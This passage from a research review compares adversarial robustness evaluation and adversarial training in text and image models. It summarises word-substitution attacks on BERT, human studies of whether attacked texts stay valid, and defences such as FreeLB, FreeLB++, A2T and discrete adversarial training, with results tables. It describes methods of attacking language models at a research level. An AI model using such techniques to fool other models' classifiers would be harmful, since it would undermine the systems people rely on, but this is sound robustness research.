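Li and colleagues score each attack separately, so their results have no combined figure like AutoAttack's. BERT's accuracy is 19.1% against TextFooler, 23.5% against TextBugger and 27.2% against BERT-Attack. If an attacker could try all three on each item, BERT's accuracy would be at most 19.1% and probably lower.

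Limiting the attacker to confidence scores may matter less in text than in images. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that people testing their own models usually have full access to them and should use it. Yet in the paper's pilot experiments, using gradients to pick which words to change brought no benefit, and the main tests did not use gradients.

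The rules about what the defender may know are harder to compare. Models on RobustBench train against the same norm ball that the attacker will use, which vision researchers accept as fair. In text, Li and colleagues forbid defenders from training with the attacker's synonyms, because a real attacker can always choose a different set. The SAFER defence kept 46.6% accuracy against TextFooler when it trained with the attacker's synonyms, but only 31.8% when it used its own. Some of the gap between the two fields' robustness figures therefore exists because text defenders have a harder task.

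SAFER also shows that text has its own version of obfuscated gradients. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. When it averages the copies' scores, it keeps that 31.8%. When each copy votes and the model reports only the share of votes, the figure rises to 78.6%. Almost every copy votes the same way, so most of TextFooler's replacements leave the vote unchanged and the search stops. Li and colleagues recommend averaging for fair comparisons, because no effective attack on voting models existed. Image researchers would have asked for an adaptive attack or, on RobustBench, excluded the model because it is random.

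### How many altered texts are still valid?

Both fields calculate robustness on the assumption that an altered input keeps its original label. For images, this is fairly safe when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its range (ε = 8/255). For text, only human readers can check it, and the first checks were small. Jin and colleagues used 100 test sentences for each of two tasks, with two judges per question.

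Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. According to an automatic checker, half of TextFooler's texts also had more grammatical errors than the originals.

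"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" tightened TextFooler's constraints until people agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, along with a grammar check. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone brought success back to between 53% and 87%. Some attacks that still succeeded were very simple, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which switched BERT's answer from negative to positive.

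Those low rates probably understate how many valid adversarial examples exist, because a strict threshold also rejects good synonyms. But they suggest that Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.84 is too lenient. The two thresholds may not be comparable, though, because cosine similarity depends on the encoder that produced the vectors.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to check validity once for all researchers by building a fixed test set, AdvGLUE. They took five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and applied 14 attack methods, from TextFooler to hand-written templates. For the automatic attacks, they kept only examples that fooled three different models, and they dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and the team kept the roughly 10% for which at least four of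 them agreed on the original label. The finished set has 4,978 items. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 41.69 on it, compared with 93.16 on the original GLUE.

The drop is partly that large because the set's items, unlike GLUE's, had to fool three models to be included. A fixed set also lacks the main strength of an attack, which is that it searches for weaknesses in the particular model being tested.

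Chen and colleagues likewise found few valid examples. Their annotators accepted 25.5% of the texts from an attack that picks words to fit the context, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typo attack. In one example, BERT-Attack turned a review beginning "I love the way" into one beginning "I hate the way".

The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found a milder effect. It had 378 people judge short reviews altered by nine attacks. Readers correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts, about 17 points below the 88.78% for the originals. Accuracy varied widely by attack. Readers were correct 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, not far above guessing, and 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, which was not significantly worse than for the originals.

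That last figure is compatible with Hauser and colleagues' finding that most of TextFooler's swaps changed the meaning, since these readers judged only the sentiment. How often people label the altered text correctly also depends on the task. *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposes an attack that adds words, reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly when deciding whether two questions meant the same thing. Replacing "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised engineer" would hardly affect the sentiment of a review, but it can change the meaning of a question.

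AdvGLUE's 10% is much lower partly because it required four readers to agree. It also kept only examples that fooled three models, which may have favoured invalid ones. If an edit actually reverses the opinion in a review, every competent model will change its answer, and the filter will keep the edit as a successful attack. None of these studies supports a single percentage for text attacks in general, but all of them found that some widely used attacks produce many invalid examples.

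Researchers also disagree about whether an altered text has to look natural. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected computer involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such texts would fail as fake news or phishing, which have to get past a person as well as a filter. Morris and colleagues say it depends on the situation, since someone who downloads an illegal copy of a document doesn't care that a program altered it.

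Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be imperceptible, and they doubt that a single similarity threshold can work for every attack. A review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take" may fail an automatic check for natural language, although real users type such things and readers understand them. Their alternative is to measure accuracy at several sizes of change and give more weight to the small ones, which are more likely to be valid. If θ₁, θ₂, … are the scores from the largest change to the smallest, the running total starts at V₁ = θ₁ and continues with

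Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With three sizes of change and β set to 0.5, the smallest counts for half of the final score and the other two for a quarter each.

They also report average accuracy alongside the usual worst-case accuracy. If a model correctly handles 99 of 100 altered versions of a review, it scores 0% on that review in the worst case and 99% on average. A security researcher would want the worst-case score, while a developer worried about ordinary typos would want the average.

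### Tests in which the right answer changes

Every attack described so far tests whether a model keeps its answer when the input changes. A model that calls every review positive would pass, because no substitution could change its answer. On a balanced set of reviews, it would keep 50% accuracy under attack, far more than an undefended BERT does.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, catch this kind of failure. Experts make small edits to a test example that usually change its right answer, such as replacing "one of the best films" with "one of the worst films". Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on any set whose right answers differ.

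CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, extends the older idea of a challenge set. A tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or the order of events, and writes templates that generate many cases for each. Depending on the test, the model has to give a known answer, keep its answer after an irrelevant change, or shift it in a stated direction. In one case that Wang and colleagues used for AdvGLUE, a sentence states that Tony and Marilyn were both executives and that Marilyn is now an assistant. All three of their models wrongly classified the sentence as not answering a question about Tony's profession.

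La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that such abilities should be part of the definition of robustness. In their view, much of NLP took over the image researchers' definition, which calls a model f robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x is the list of word embeddings and ‖·‖ₚ is the chosen norm. They have three objections. Most points in that ball belong to no word, yet a wrong answer at one of them is enough to spoil a proof. The definition covers swaps of single words, so a model that is robust around "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". And words such as "good" and "bad" can have close embeddings, in which case the definition demands the same answer for opposite reviews. Restricting the ball to real words removes only the first problem.

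Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule that turns a text into a set of new ones. The rule for simple negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "it is false that the movie is good", and the correct label changes with it. Let p be the model's performance on the task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, and p′ its performance on the new texts. The model is robust to the rule if

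E[p′] ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. For example, 90% accuracy on a balanced two-way task gives p = 0.8. With τ = 0.05 the model needs at least 0.75 on the negated texts, which is 87.5% accuracy.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained four kinds of small network on film reviews. All were about 90% accurate on ordinary test reviews but only 40% to 48% accurate on templates with negation. BERT, without any training for robustness, was about as accurate as they were on ordinary reviews but 79% accurate on the templates, so accuracy on ordinary reviews did not show how much the models differed in handling negation.

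They also tested networks trained to be robust in the image researchers' sense and concluded that these were no better at handling language, but the results were less consistent than that. Robust training lowered one design's accuracy on reviews with mixed praise and criticism from 47% to about 29%, but it raised another's accuracy on negation from 38% to between 47% and 50%, which is still no better than guessing. The balls were also tiny, with ε at most 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, so they probably contained few words besides the originals. The experiment shows that this training did not teach negation, but it provides little evidence about models that can withstand real word substitutions.

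The image researchers' definition has a great practical advantage because it can be measured. Anyone can check with arithmetic whether an altered image is within the allowed distance of the original, without looking at the pictures. If two laboratories attack the same model, the lower accuracy is the better estimate of its robustness. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", but they still prefer a narrow test that gives reliable numbers.

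Semantic robustness has no such check. Its definition assumes an oracle that always gives the right answer and rejects texts that do not belong to the task. In practice, people have to write templates or read the new texts, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concede that their notion is harder to implement. A model can also learn the templates instead of the language, much as Jia and Liang's retrained program learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added negated examples to the training data, average accuracy on unseen negated examples rose only from 49.2% to 54.9%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90.4% to 88.4%.

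But ease of measurement is a weaker argument for the narrow definition in text than in images. A program can count changed words and compute a cosine similarity, but the label may no longer hold even when both measures show little change. Text researchers who use the narrow definition still have to pay people to read the altered text, so they lose much of the convenience it offers for images.

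## Adversarial training moved from pixels to word embeddings

Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial images. At every training step, the developer alters the current batch of pictures to raise the model's loss as far as possible, then updates the model on the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

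The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on those altered pictures.

Adversarial training usually lowers an image model's accuracy on unaltered images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, and describes the conflict between robustness and accuracy as widely accepted among vision researchers. Language researchers who borrowed the method mostly found that it raised accuracy on unaltered text. They altered word embeddings instead of pixels, and for several years they used the method to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks.

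### Perturbed embeddings without an attacker

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text model. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. For IMDB film reviews, it represented each word by an embedding of 256 numbers. An average review has 239 words, so its embeddings, placed end to end, form a list of about 61,000 numbers. The training adds a perturbation to that list.

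Pixels have a fixed range, but a text model learns its own embeddings. It could therefore cheat by making every embedding very long, so that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised each word's vector v:

v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

They computed the mean E(v) and variance Var(v) over the whole vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data, and used them to normalize the embeddings. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, however long the original vectors were.

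The perturbation comes from one gradient calculation:

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

The gradient g points towards embeddings that make the correct answer y more probable, and the minus sign reverses that direction. Dividing by the length of g gives r an L2 norm of exactly ε. If g were (3, 4) and ε were 1, r would be (−0.6, −0.8). This method moves the more influential value further, while FGSM would use only the signs and move both values by the same amount. The model then trains on the sum of its loss at s and its loss at s + r. With ε = 5, which worked well on IMDB, an evenly spread perturbation would move each embedding value in a review of average length by about 0.02, or 2% of a standard deviation.

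The virtual variant needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could add 50,000 unlabelled reviews to the 25,000 labelled ones. In place of the correct answer, it uses the model's own output on the unaltered text and looks for the r that changes that output most. It measures the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. At r = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the procedure first takes a tiny random step and computes the gradient at that point.

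| Extra training on IMDB | Reviews it uses | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.39% |
| Random perturbations | labelled | 7.20% |
| Random perturbations | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

The best published error at the time was 5.94%, from a more complicated network. The adversarial search accounts for only part of the fall from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations of the same reviews achieved about two-fifths of that reduction, and adversarial training on labelled reviews alone reached 6.21%.

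Virtual adversarial training also failed once, on short snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, where it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training data had 9,596 labelled snippets and 7.9 million unlabelled texts. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled texts had dominated training, so the model learned to keep its answers stable at the expense of getting them right.

The training also rearranged the embeddings. All the models had first learned to predict words from their context, which places "good" near "bad" because both describe the same nouns. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. When two words with opposite labels lie close together, a small perturbation can carry one most of the way to the other, so adversarial training favors separating them.

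Miyato and colleagues proposed adversarial training on word embeddings "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, to reduce overfitting. They did not intend it as a defense against attackers, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

### FreeLB

By 2019 most language researchers built classifiers by fine-tuning a large model such as BERT rather than training one from scratch. The model had already learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning used a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues added adversarial training to fine-tuning.

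They wanted the several steps of PGD instead of Miyato's single step, but each step takes a full forward and backward pass through the model, and ordinary training needs only one pass per batch. Their algorithm gets more out of those passes. For a batch of texts with embeddings X, it works as follows:

1. Choose a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ and compute two gradients from the loss, one for the parameters and one for δ.
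3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and project it back to the edge of the ball if it has gone outside.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

Standard PGD training updates the model using only the final perturbation. FreeLB also uses the intermediate ones, whose parameter gradients require almost no computation beyond what PGD already does. The effect resembles training on a batch K times as large, where K is the number of perturbation steps, hence the name Free Large-Batch. FreeLB still needs K passes, while ordinary fine-tuning needs one. FreeAT, an earlier method, updated the parameters after every step, so each perturbation was computed for a slightly outdated model.

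Dropout caused a similar mismatch. It switches off a random part of the network at each pass to limit overfitting, so successive PGD steps would attack different networks. Zhu and colleagues kept the same part switched off through all K steps. On RTE, a small inference task within GLUE, RoBERTa scored 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB when dropout changed between steps, and 88.1% with FreeLB when it stayed fixed.

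On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 score comes from an ensemble of seven models for each task. Among the individual tasks, BERT-base improved from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE but got slightly worse at recognising paraphrases in MRPC.

Zhu and colleagues tested robustness only in the embedding space. They measured how far 2,000 steps of PGD around each example could raise the loss. On all three tasks they tried, the loss rose less for FreeLB than for ordinary fine-tuning. They also called their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, since it can make changes that no edit could produce. That is true only if the ball of radius ε around each embedding is large enough to contain the edits. Replacing a word moves its embedding to another word's, which can be much further away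 than ε, so a model that is stable within a small ball may still fail when a word is replaced.

### A wider search makes it a defence

Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 as part of their comparison of defences against word substitution. They removed the projection in FreeLB's fourth step, so that the perturbation δ could keep moving away from the original text, and increased the number of steps to 30 on the AG News topics and 10 on IMDB. After t steps of length α, δ can have a norm of up to tα, so more steps mean a wider search. They called the result FreeLB++.

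Their AG News results cover eleven defences, all applied to BERT. The last three columns give accuracy under attack.

| Defence | What it adds | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | attacked texts in the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | attacked texts and blends of examples | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
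| PGD | embedding perturbations | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | embedding perturbations | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| TA-VAT | embedding perturbations | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | embedding perturbations | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| DNE | mixtures of synonyms' embeddings | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | mixtures of synonyms' embeddings | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
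| SAFER | averaging over altered copies | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | averaging over altered copies | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | wider embedding perturbations | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

Every method that perturbs embeddings within a norm ball beats undefended BERT under all three attacks, and none reduces clean accuracy. Perturbing embeddings therefore gives some protection against actual word substitutions, although the technique's first users had recommended it only for regularisation.

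FreeLB++ has by far the highest accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger, but it ranks only seventh of the eleven defences under BERT-Attack. Each figure comes from 1,000 test items, so its two-point gap behind plain FreeLB under BERT-Attack could be chance, but its eight-point gap behind RanMASK probably is not. BERT-Attack uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context, while TextFooler and TextBugger pick words with similar embeddings. Training with wider embedding perturbations may prepare a model better for TextFooler and TextBugger than for BERT-Attack.

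Against an attacker who could try all three attacks on each item, FreeLB++ would keep at most 41.8% accuracy and data augmentation at most 38.6%. These limits are 3.2 points apart, whereas the two scores under TextFooler are 13 points apart. Data augmentation also has an unfair advantage, since the defender has to know the attack in advance to produce the training texts. All three attacks predate FreeLB++, and an adaptive attack might lower its score further.

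The results on IMDB are more consistent. Undefended BERT's accuracy falls from 92.1% to between 5.3% and 10.3%, depending on the attack. FreeLB++ scores between 39.9% and 45.3%, the highest under all three attacks, though SAFER comes within 1.4 points under BERT-Attack.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of the ball's size. PGD training with ε = 0.01, a typical setting, gave 21.8% accuracy against TextFooler on AG News, hardly better than no defence. Accuracy rose to 43.6% with ε = 0.1 and to 45.2% with no limit on ε. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing larger perturbations, and a simple method with a large ball beat more elaborate methods that used small ones.

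### Perturbed embeddings compared with real substitutions

The obvious alternative is to train on altered text, as image researchers train on altered images. The main obstacle was speed. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T, a faster word-substitution attack designed for training. TextFooler runs the model once per word to rank the words, whereas A2T ranks them all with a single gradient calculation and checks similarity with a smaller encoder. A2T took 5,988 seconds for a job that took TextFooler 17,268. Yoo and Qi also generated the altered texts before each round of training instead of before each update, and for only part of the training data.

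On IMDB, this training cut A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%. It also cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack not used in the training, from 85.0% to 66.0%. But TextFooler's success rate fell only slightly on short film reviews, from 91.6% to 90.6%, and rose on Yelp reviews, from 55.9% to 57.9%.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained BERT to classify film reviews in eight ways and then ran four word-substitution attacks on each model. These are their IMDB results for five of the models:

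| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success | Average success, four attacks | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.49% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 79 |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.80% | 94.7% | 66.2% | 158 |
| A2T | 92.59% | 86.5% | 59.5% | 1,601 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 72.8% | 52.6% | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 211 |

Altinisik and colleagues concluded that training on altered text gives better robustness and training on perturbed embeddings gives better accuracy. The accuracy claim is well supported. PGD on embeddings also gave the best accuracy on short film reviews and on Yelp reviews, which none of the models had seen in training. Altinisik and colleagues believed they were the first to report such a gain in language models trained on perturbed embeddings, but Miyato and colleagues had reported one six years earlier.

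Their conclusion about robustness needs a qualification, because the most robust model on IMDB was trained without any attack. Its training data instead included back-translated reviews, which are paraphrases made by machine-translating a review into another language and back. On short reviews, back-translation worked about as well as the best training on altered text.

The result for PGD on embeddings also conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found that the same kind of training lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 88.8% to 72.3%. Altinisik and colleagues saw it rise from 80.6% to 94.7%. They had limited the perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.003, even less than the 0.01 that had barely helped on AG News. A limit that small would be expected to give little protection, but it does not explain why the model became more vulnerable to TextFooler. A2T's success rate against the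 model fell from 59.5% to 43.0%. The experiment is good evidence against small perturbations as a defence, but Altinisik and colleagues did not test the larger ones that had worked for Li and colleagues.

### Why clean accuracy rises

FreeLB++ searches widely for perturbations, yet its model kept 95.1% clean accuracy on AG News, compared with 94.5% for undefended BERT. This is evidence against the explanation that perturbations in text are too small to do any harm. But the same experiments show a trade-off at larger sizes. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps and accuracy under attack with 30, so the extra robustness between those settings came with some loss of clean accuracy. Language researchers may have been working in a range where both could improve, and clean accuracy may fall at higher levels of robustness. Researchers can't check this by comparing values of ε across the two fields,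 because distances between embeddings and distances between pictures have no common scale.

Regularisation during fine-tuning is a more promising explanation. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples, and perturbing the examples makes overfitting harder. FreeLB's results partly fit this explanation. RoBERTa gained 3.6 points on CoLA, a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only about 0.4 on two tasks with more than 360,000 each. However, the tasks use different metrics, and the gain was only 0.7 on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples.

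The method also helps in pre-training, so reduced overfitting on small labelled sets cannot fully explain its benefits. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which uses the virtual variant while a model learns to fill in hidden words. This variant suits the task because several words often fit a gap, which makes the original word an unreliable label.

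Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia for a million steps, adding ALUM, their adversarial training method, halfway through. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model had an F1 score of 90.8 on SQuAD, compared with 88.5 for standard BERT. Another BERT, given ordinary training for about as long as ALUM took, scored 89.6, so extra computing time accounts for roughly half the gain. RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text. Further ordinary training barely changed its accuracy on a large inference task (90.2% to 90.3%), while further training with ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

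ALUM also raised BERT's F1 score from 54.0 to 60.4 on Jia and Liang's AddSent distractors. Liu and colleagues count this as a gain in robustness, but they tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and did not attack it directly.

They suggested that accuracy may also have risen because perturbing embeddings keeps the altered inputs closer to real data than perturbing raw inputs does, but they did not test this. Altinisik and colleagues examined neurons in BERT models trained to label parts of speech and argued that adversarial training makes them more specialised. After PGD training, adjectives made up 60% of the words that most strongly activated the relevant neurons, compared with 13% before. For past-tense verbs, however, the share fell from 100% to zero, so the pattern is too uneven to explain much.

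The last candidate explanation is discreteness, though discrete changes do not always lower accuracy. Embedding perturbations may help because they are small and continuous, while real word swaps would lower accuracy as pixel changes do. But when Yoo and Qi trained BERT on real swaps using A2T, its clean accuracy on IMDB rose from 93.97% to 94.49%. Accuracy also rose slightly on two other review datasets and fell slightly on SNLI, an inference task. A version of A2T that took its replacements from a language model lowered accuracy on all four datasets, to 93.05% on IMDB. Yoo and Qi think the language model often proposed words that changed the meaning, which would have made some training labels wrong. Altinisik and colleagues found that ordinary A2T also lowered accuracy, so the evidence is mixed.

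Regularisation explains more of the results than any other account, provided it applies to pre-training as well as to training on small labelled sets. It also fits the early gains on handwritten digits and the later gains on photographs from methods such as AdvProp and discrete adversarial training. Vision researchers measured the trade-off between robustness and accuracy while pursuing robustness against strong attacks, whereas most language researchers chose their settings for accuracy. Some of the apparent difference between images and text therefore comes from researchers' different goals.

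### FreeLB on a larger model

Researchers still use FreeLB in 2026, sometimes only as a baseline for newer defences. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the language model Llama 3 8B, using three PGD steps and values of ε between 0.15 and 0.6. The paper then attacked the models with typos and word substitutions.

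| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

Clean accuracy rises on every task, as it did with BERT. Under attack, FreeLB helps on two tasks and hurts on the other two, badly on CSQA. Abouzaid and colleagues blame the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete edits at test time.

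These numbers should be treated with caution because the preprint still has placeholders in some table cells, and the undefended model scores higher on HotpotQA under attack than without one. FreeLB normally adds a point or two to clean accuracy, so gains of 25 and 30 points suggest that something else also differed between the models. The results do not establish how well FreeLB protects current models, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence that higher accuracy on unaltered text does not predict robustness.

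Other researchers have returned to embedding perturbations with an attacker in mind, to train chat models to refuse harmful requests.

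## Text-style adversarial training moved back to images

Adversarial training had improved the clean accuracy of text models, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to achieve the same gain for images in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. They suspected that the gain came from text being discrete. An attack on text may produce a typo that a person could make, whereas the pixel noise from an image attack hardly resembles the difficult images that occur in practice. They therefore turned images into sequences of symbols and altered the symbols, a method they called discrete adversarial training (DAT).

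FreeLB, one of the two papers they cite for the text result, weakens their premise. It perturbs continuous word embeddings and never produces a real word, so discrete perturbations can't be the reason it raises accuracy.

### Pictures as sequences of codes

DAT relies on VQGAN, an image generator with three parts. An encoder turns a picture into a grid of short vectors. A codebook holds a fixed list of vectors z₁ to z_K, which VQGAN learns during its own training, and a quantisation step replaces each vector v in the grid with the nearest one on the list:

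q(v) = the entry zₖ that minimises ‖v − zₖ‖

A decoder then turns the grid back into a picture. VQGAN is trained to reproduce its input, while a second network is trained to tell the reproductions from real photographs.

In the main experiments, the codebook had 16,384 entries of four numbers each, and the grid was one-eighth the width and height of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, becomes 784 codes. Mao and colleagues call these codes visual words, but the codes have no synonyms, so there is no list of harmless replacements for a substitution attack such as TextFooler to use. Trying every combination of codes would take far too long, so the researchers used gradients.

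The quantisation step blocks the gradient just as rounding pixel values does. A slight change to v normally leaves its nearest codebook entry the same, so the derivative is zero. The remedy is similar too. Write x̂ for the reconstructed picture and v_q for the quantised vectors. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the original picture x is

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂x̂ · ∂x̂/∂v_q · ∂v_q/∂v · ∂v/∂x

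Only the third factor, ∂v_q/∂v, is a problem. The straight-through estimate treats it as 1, ignoring the effect of quantisation, and copies the gradient at v_q to v.

Running the calculation backwards through the decoder and the encoder would still more than triple the memory and computing that ordinary adversarial training needs. A good reconstruction x̂ is almost identical to x, so Mao and colleagues took a bigger shortcut, treating the whole of VQGAN as if it changed nothing and using ∂L/∂x̂ directly. They compared pictures of the two gradients side by side and judged the approximation accurate.

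For each batch of pictures x with labels y, with Q standing for encoding, quantising and decoding, DAT works as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Q(x).
2. Run the classifier on x̂ and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to x̂.
3. Multiply that gradient by α, normally 0.1, to get the perturbation δ.
4. Add δ to the original picture and pass the result through VQGAN again, which gives x′ = Q(x + δ).
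5. Update the classifier to reduce its loss on x′.

VQGAN stays fixed throughout. At α = 0.1 the perturbation changes only 3.8% of the codes, or about 30 of the 784, because most vectors still map to the same entry. DAT sets no limit on the size of δ. It takes about 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for adversarial training with ten attack steps.

Developers discard VQGAN after training. Keeping it in front of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, raised accuracy against the FGSM attack from 30.7% to 55.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.5% to 74.8%. The FGSM result may overstate the gain in robustness, because VQGAN's quantisation step can hide gradients from the attack.

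### Results on ImageNet

Mao and colleagues tested DAT on three networks. Two of them are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The larger transformer, ViT-Huge, had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a form of pre-training called MAE, and the researchers applied DAT only during fine-tuning.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | DamageNet | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
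|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.13% | 12.19% | 5.94% | 76.70 | 7.38% |
| ResNet-50, DAT | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% | 74.16 | 10.80% |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 79.91% | 44.32% | 45.24% | 54.50 | 16.62% |
| ViT-B/16, DAT | 81.46% | 51.82% | 45.70% | 44.65 | 23.13% |
| MAE ViT-Huge, ordinary | 86.90% | 60.16% | 64.36% | 33.92 | 26.36% |
| MAE ViT-Huge, DAT | 87.02% | 63.77% | 70.42% | 31.40 | 32.77% |

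DamageNet is a fixed set of adversarial images made by attacking other models. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage to photographs. Its results are reported as error, so lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet replaces an object's texture but keeps its shape.

Every score in the table improved. The method also raised the average precision of four object detectors by 0.1 to 0.9 points on ordinary images and about 2 points on corrupted ones.

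Chance could account for much of ResNet-50's 0.39-point gain in clean accuracy, because two nearly identical ways of training the network gave results 0.28 points apart. It scored 76.38% when Mao and colleagues set α to zero, so that it trained on plain reconstructions, and 76.10% when they restored α but limited changes in pixel values to 1/255. The 1.55-point gain for ViT-B/16 is much harder to attribute to chance.

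### Stronger attacks

The main table is little evidence of how DAT would fare against a determined attacker, because FGSM takes a single step and DamageNet was not built against the networks under test. Mao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, the procedure behind RobustBench, and found that DAT helped at all three perturbation sizes they tried. The largest was 1/255, a quarter of the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. They also found improvements against two attacks outside the norm ball, one that removes detail from a picture and one that changes its colours in ways people hardly notice.

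Another group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), later obtained a much worse result when they attacked pretrained DAT networks while testing a successor to the method in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*. DAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 23.5% to 33.0% against FGSM, but only from 1.0% to 5.9% against PGD. It raised ViT-B's accuracy against PGD from 24.7% to 26.2%. Against AutoAttack, ViT-B scored 0.0% with or without DAT.

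The two AutoAttack results can both be true. Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of their perturbations, and a model may withstand changes of 1/255 but fail completely at larger ones. Their undefended ResNet-50 also kept about twice the FGSM accuracy that Mao and colleagues had measured, so the two groups probably used different settings. On the other benchmarks that both papers report, Zhou and colleagues' figures for DAT are within about 0.1 points of the originals and look copied, so they do not count as an independent replication.

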